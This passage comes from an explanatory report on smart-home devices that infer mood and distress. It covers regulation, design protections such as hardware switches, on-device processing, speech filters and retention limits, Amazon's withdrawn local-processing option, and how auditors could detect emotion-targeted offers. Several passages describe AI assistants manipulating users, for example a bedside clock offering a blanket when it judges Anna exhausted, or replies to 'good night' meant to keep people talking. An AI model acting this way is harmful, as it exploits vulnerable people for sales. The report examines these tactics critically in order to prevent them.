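Separating the data may not be enough. If one model both detects distress and recommends products, training it on sales could teach it to use signs of distress when choosing recommendations, even if departments never share files. A regulator could instead regulate outcomes by prohibiting companies from making more offers, or more expensive ones, to people when they sound distressed than at other times. Inspectors could use matched recordings to check compliance, without having to prove that the model had inferred anything.

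Lawmakers would also have to decide who receives an alert. For someone living alone, a message to a relative could save a life. But if the assistant heard Anna crying after an argument with Tom, it might alert Tom because he is the emergency contact on the household account.

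## Technical and design limits

A device's design can provide some protections that the law does not. Each protection in the table interrupts at least one step in the process of recording a signal, extracting features from it, estimating a mental state and acting on that estimate.

| Measure | What it blocks | What can still happen | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware switch or shutter | The signal | Other sensors keep running | Anyone who can reach it |
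| Processing on the device | The signal leaving the home | Features, estimate and action | The maker, with an update |
| Camera that keeps no footage | Storage of the signal | The device stores estimates as text | The maker |
| Low-resolution or non-camera sensor | Some features | Inference from movement, sleep or breathing | Nobody, without new hardware |
| Speech filter | Features of the voice | Inference from the words | Whoever runs the filter |
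| Short retention | Old signals and features | Inference from today's data and saved averages | The maker |
| Separate accounts | Other residents' access to the log | The company's own inferences | Often the main account holder |
| Limit on use | The action | Everything before the action | The company |

### Switches and shutters

A hardware switch cuts the microphone's electrical connection, so software can't turn it back on. Apple (2024) describes a hardware disconnect that cuts off the microphone on its recent laptops when the lid is closed. A mute button that only sends a request to the software is weaker, though the two controls can look identical from outside. A lens shutter is the easiest protection for a visitor, such as a nanny, to check because it can be seen without an account.

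However, switching off a microphone also disables features people want. Anna can't set a timer by voice while the microphone is off, so she will probably leave it on. Muting the speaker doesn't stop the television or the door sensor from collecting data, and Tom can unmute it when she leaves the room. Muting causes the most difficulty for people who rely on voice control because they can't see a screen or reach a light switch. If Anna's father falls in the kitchen and can't get up, he can't unmute the speaker to call for help.

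### Processing on the device

*Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Apple's HomeView analyses sound and video locally in "exclaves", which run separately from the main operating system. In the background mode, an exclave discards the raw data after analysis and passes on only specified results, such as that it has recognised an enrolled user or detected a particular sound. In the active mode, the main system can receive full audio and video only after a separate controller confirms that the indicator light is on and has been visible for long enough.

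*Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an Apple post stating that neither apps nor Apple can access the data processed in an exclave. If that is true, Apple employees can't browse background recordings the way Ring's staff allegedly browsed customers' videos. Apple audits the exclaves' interfaces itself, but outsiders also study the exclaves, and *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) announces a forthcoming conference talk on flaws in them.

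Local processing limits who else can get the data, but not what the device does with it. Suppose a company's bedside clocks all download the same catalogue of offers each night. At 01:10, Anna's clock estimates that she is exhausted and offers her a $60 blanket from the catalogue. No recording, feature or estimate leaves the bedroom, and if she accepts, the company receives an ordinary order. The offer is as manipulative as if a remote server had chosen it. It is also harder to detect, because an auditor watching the home's internet traffic would see only the order.

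The company could build such a clock without Anna's data by training the model on data from paid volunteers and sending it to every home in an update. Small models that run on a device are still poor at reading faces, but they may improve. In the MindZero tests, a small model with special training sped up household chores about as much as one of Google's larger models.

Even very limited results can reveal a person's routine if they are stored over time. If a device passes on only "Anna recognised" and the time, a year of such entries could show when she gets up, when she goes to bed and how often she is away overnight. An exclave controls which results leave it but cannot control how long the rest of the system stores them.

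A small model running locally handles complicated requests less well than a large one on a server. Local processing suits narrow tasks in elder care, such as recognising a smoke alarm for someone who is deaf, much better than open-ended conversation.

### Cameras that keep no footage

Most of what is known about Apple's unannounced home camera comes from the journalist Mark Gurman, who reported in October 2026 that it would record no video. Barr (2026), in *Apple’s Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test*, describes sensors shaped like a tube of lip balm that take pictures at a very low frame rate and resolution for AI to interpret. Li Ying (2026), in *苹果，正研发不“录像”的摄像头*, writes that users would receive only written descriptions, such as which family member had come in, and that it is unclear whether all the processing would happen on the device. Kerns (2026),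 in *Apple could one-up Nest with a proper monitored home security service*, reports that Apple plans to connect the camera to a home monitoring service.

If the camera stored only written descriptions, nobody could leak a video of Anna getting undressed. But the descriptions would keep the information most useful for manipulation, because they are already close to an estimate of what someone is doing or feeling. Text is also much easier to search than video. If the descriptions mentioned crying, Tom could find every instance in seconds. Barr cites Recall as a warning. This Microsoft feature turned screenshots of a computer into searchable text, which security researchers found they could easily access.

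The main drawback, as Gurman acknowledges, is the lack of footage to use as evidence. Police and insurers usually want footage after a burglary, and residents may need it too. The mother in the study of daily reports objected to the description "mostly sedentary", and a nanny accused of ignoring a crying baby might want to show what she was really doing. If the only record is the AI's description, neither can prove it wrong. A son who reads that his mother is lying on the floor also can't look to see whether she has fallen or is doing her exercises.

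### Low resolution and sensors without pictures

How much a camera can reveal about a face depends on its resolution, its field of view and how far away the face is. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a width of six metres at a distance of three metres, so a face 15 centimetres wide takes up a fortieth of the picture's width. That is about 104 pixels in a 13-megapixel picture about 4,160 pixels wide, but only 4 in a picture 160 pixels wide.

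Researchers often train expression models on faces 48 pixels wide, and a face 4 pixels wide can't show a smile. But if Anna leans to within half a metre of the lens, her face is 24 pixels wide even in the small picture. The reported Apple camera also has to recognise faces. If it captures enough detail to distinguish Anna from Tom, it can probably sometimes detect whether she is smiling.

Sensors that take no pictures can still support guesses about mental states. Data from the Korean home sensors helped account for depression on the days used to build the model, and EQ-Radio could often identify emotions in people who were sitting still.

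A better approach is to decide what the device needs to detect, then choose the sensor that reveals the least beyond that. In *SoK*, He, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 94 pairings of a sensor with something it might detect at home, such as whether an adult is nearby. Many of the sensors collected more data than the task required, and many didn't need cloud storage. A device that turns off the lights only has to detect that the room is empty, so it doesn't need a camera.

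The review also found that many sensors work poorly for people of some ages or with some disabilities. A motion sensor may fail to detect someone who sits still for hours, so the lights turn off while they are still in the room. A floor mat that identifies people by their walk does not work for someone in a wheelchair. In such cases, a more intrusive sensor may be the only one that works.

### Removing emotion from speech

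A speech filter separates the words from the way someone says them. It estimates the sequence of speech sounds, replaces the speaker's pitch and vocal quality with more neutral ones, and generates new audio. The new audio keeps the words but loses many of the features that emotion models use.

Some of the best figures on filtering emotion out of speech come from a voice anonymisation competition. In *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024) asked teams to hide a speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. The organisers' own example systems preserved emotion poorly, which makes them useful as emotion filters. One cut an emotion recogniser's accuracy from about 71 to about 38 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. In a separate test on people reading aloud, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose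 only from about 2 to about 4 per cent.

The protection may be weaker in practice, because the emotion recogniser was trained on unaltered speech. A company could train a new one on filtered speech and perhaps recover some of the lost performance. Words also carry emotion, and the best untrained audio language model that Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested kept most of its score when given only transcripts, so even a perfect filter would have done little to stop it. A filter helps most when emotion shows in the voice but not in the words, as when someone makes an ordinary request while sounding miserable.

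A voice filter that hides identity also prevents the assistant from telling residents apart by voice, unless it identifies them before the filter runs. The filter might also remove signs of fear from a call for help. Speech recognisers already misunderstand people with impaired speech more often, and the average error rate doesn't show how the filter affects them. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words, so the filter can't simply flatten it.

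Where the filter runs matters as much as its accuracy, because the maker can turn off a filter that is part of its own software.

### Deleting data quickly

Deleting data soon after it is collected removes the history that shows what is normal for a person. EQ-Radio did 15 percentage points better on people whose data it had trained on, which gives a rough idea of how much a personal history can help. Strict deletion would also lose some of the benefits of that history in elder care, where it can help detect cognitive decline, for example, from changes in how someone talks to a voice assistant.

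A device can also delete every recording and still keep a baseline. Each morning it could update one number:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × last night's sleep

If Anna's average is 7 hours and she sleeps for 4, the new average is 6.85. The device can then delete that night's data and still detect the next time she sleeps much less than usual. Each night's influence on the average halves in about two weeks. A company could therefore truthfully promise to delete its sleep recordings every day and still identify the mornings after Anna sleeps badly.

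To prevent this, a retention limit has to cover averages, labels and transcripts as well as recordings. It also has to take effect early, because the early part of the ChatGPT histories revealed most of what the full histories did about country and gender.

### Separate accounts

If Anna has her own account with a private log, Tom can't read her question about divorce lawyers. Of the measures here, separate accounts most directly address control within the household. They do little to protect Anna from the company, and may even help it, because Tom's television viewing would no longer be mixed up with hers.

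It is hard to identify who is using the device. He, Zhao and colleagues point out that people inside a home often have more reason to get around its controls than a distant hacker, and don't need technical skill to do it. They can hold up a photograph, play a recording of someone's voice or borrow a phone. HomeView requires a registered and recently unlocked phone or tablet, which should make this harder, but a resident without such a device can't have a profile.

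The safest design for visitors stores nothing about anyone it doesn't recognise. A camera still has to examine every face to find out which ones to ignore, so this limits storage but not sensing.

Separate accounts can also make care harder. A man with dementia may forget how to sign in, and his daughter may need to see his medication reminders. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues, 2025) suggests that generative AI could adjust permissions as relationships change, for instance as a child grows up. But the AI would have to infer those relationships from household data, and it might mistake a controlling partner for a carer.

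### An option that Amazon withdrew

In 2021 Amazon let some Echo owners process their voice recordings on the speaker. With "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" turned on, the speaker transcribed each request and sent Amazon the text without the sound, which filtered out the voice entirely.

Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025. It emailed affected customers but made no public announcement, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. Amazon said it made the change because Alexa's new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud. It moved customers who did nothing to "Don't save recordings", BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports. Under that setting, Amazon receives the recording and deletes it after processing. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the change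 also disabled Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, so these customers lost a tool for keeping residents' requests apart.

Amazon had a reasonable argument, since a speaker can't run a large language model and, according to KIRO 7, fewer than 0.03 per cent of Echo users had chosen the option. But low use is weak evidence that people didn't want it, because it worked on only three Echo models, and Albayaydh and colleagues note that people often accept permissive defaults because they don't know about the alternatives or can't find them. The speakers could probably have kept transcribing requests and sent the text to the new language models, though any feature that needs the sound wouldn't have worked.

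This shows that a maker can remove a privacy protection from a device someone already owns, though not that Amazon uses the recordings to estimate mood. Amazon still changes older speakers remotely. In October 2026 it removed the voice commands for the audio input on several Echo models (Keverenge, 2026, *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*). That change was trivial, but a maker can use the same remote access to remove any safeguard that exists only in software, which it cannot do with a plastic shutter.

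### Limiting use instead of collection

Apart from separate accounts, the measures so far restrict what a system can sense, send or keep. A limit on use allows the inference but forbids certain actions based on it, such as advertising, setting a price, or persuading someone to keep talking or keep a subscription.

Limiting how the data is used preserves the sensors' useful functions. Removing the sensors from Anna's father's flat would protect him from a cruise advertisement timed to his loneliness, but nobody would find out if he fell. With a limit on use, he could keep the fall detector without getting the advertisement. However, he would have to trust the company's promise, whereas he can check a shutter himself.

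A limit that covers only the label "low mood" still lets a company time its offers by "awake after one in the morning" and get much the same result. A limit that covers only inferred states won't stop an assistant from answering every "good night" with a promise of one more thing to tell, because that tactic worked in experiments without any estimate of how the person felt. A limit on prompts meant to keep people from leaving should therefore ban those prompts regardless of what triggers them.

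A company that promises to limit how it uses sensor data can strengthen that promise by separating its software. The program that chooses offers could receive the catalogue and the words of a shopping request, but no sound, sleep data or time of day. This would limit what data the program receives, which is much easier to inspect than how it uses the data. Some recommendations would get worse, including considerate ones, such as a quieter playlist late at night.

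### How an outsider could check

Retention prompts are the easiest to check. An auditor can say "good night" to the assistant a hundred times and record the replies. Checking prices and offers takes more work because the auditor has to compare how the assistant responds to a cheerful voice and to a weary one.

Suppose the assistant makes an offer in 10 per cent of exchanges, and the auditor tries 1,000 exchanges in each voice. By the usual standard, a difference would have to be at least about 2.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. The auditor would probably miss a rise from 10 to 12 per cent when the speaker sounds tired. Over a million such exchanges a day, that rise would mean 20,000 extra offers.

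An inspector with access to the system could test whether a person's voice affects the offer they receive by replaying each exchange, once with the real voice and once with the same words in a neutral voice. If the software's random choices were kept the same, any change in the offer would come from the voice. This test would work even on a model that never labels moods. The inspector would have to repeat it for sleep records, time of day and every other signal that might reveal the same mental state.

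The inspector also needs to know that the tested software is what runs in people's homes. A company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Devices can check this code before they install an update. Verification is harder for models that run on a company's servers, because customers can't inspect those servers.

The hardest problem for either kind of auditor is that a new test account has no history. If an assistant has learned over a year that Anna buys things after short nights, it may act on that pattern only with her. To detect this, inspectors would have to replay exchanges from real accounts, so still more people would handle the records the inspectors are trying to protect. The replay could instead run on Anna's own device and report only how often the offers changed, provided that someone other than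 the maker had written the test.
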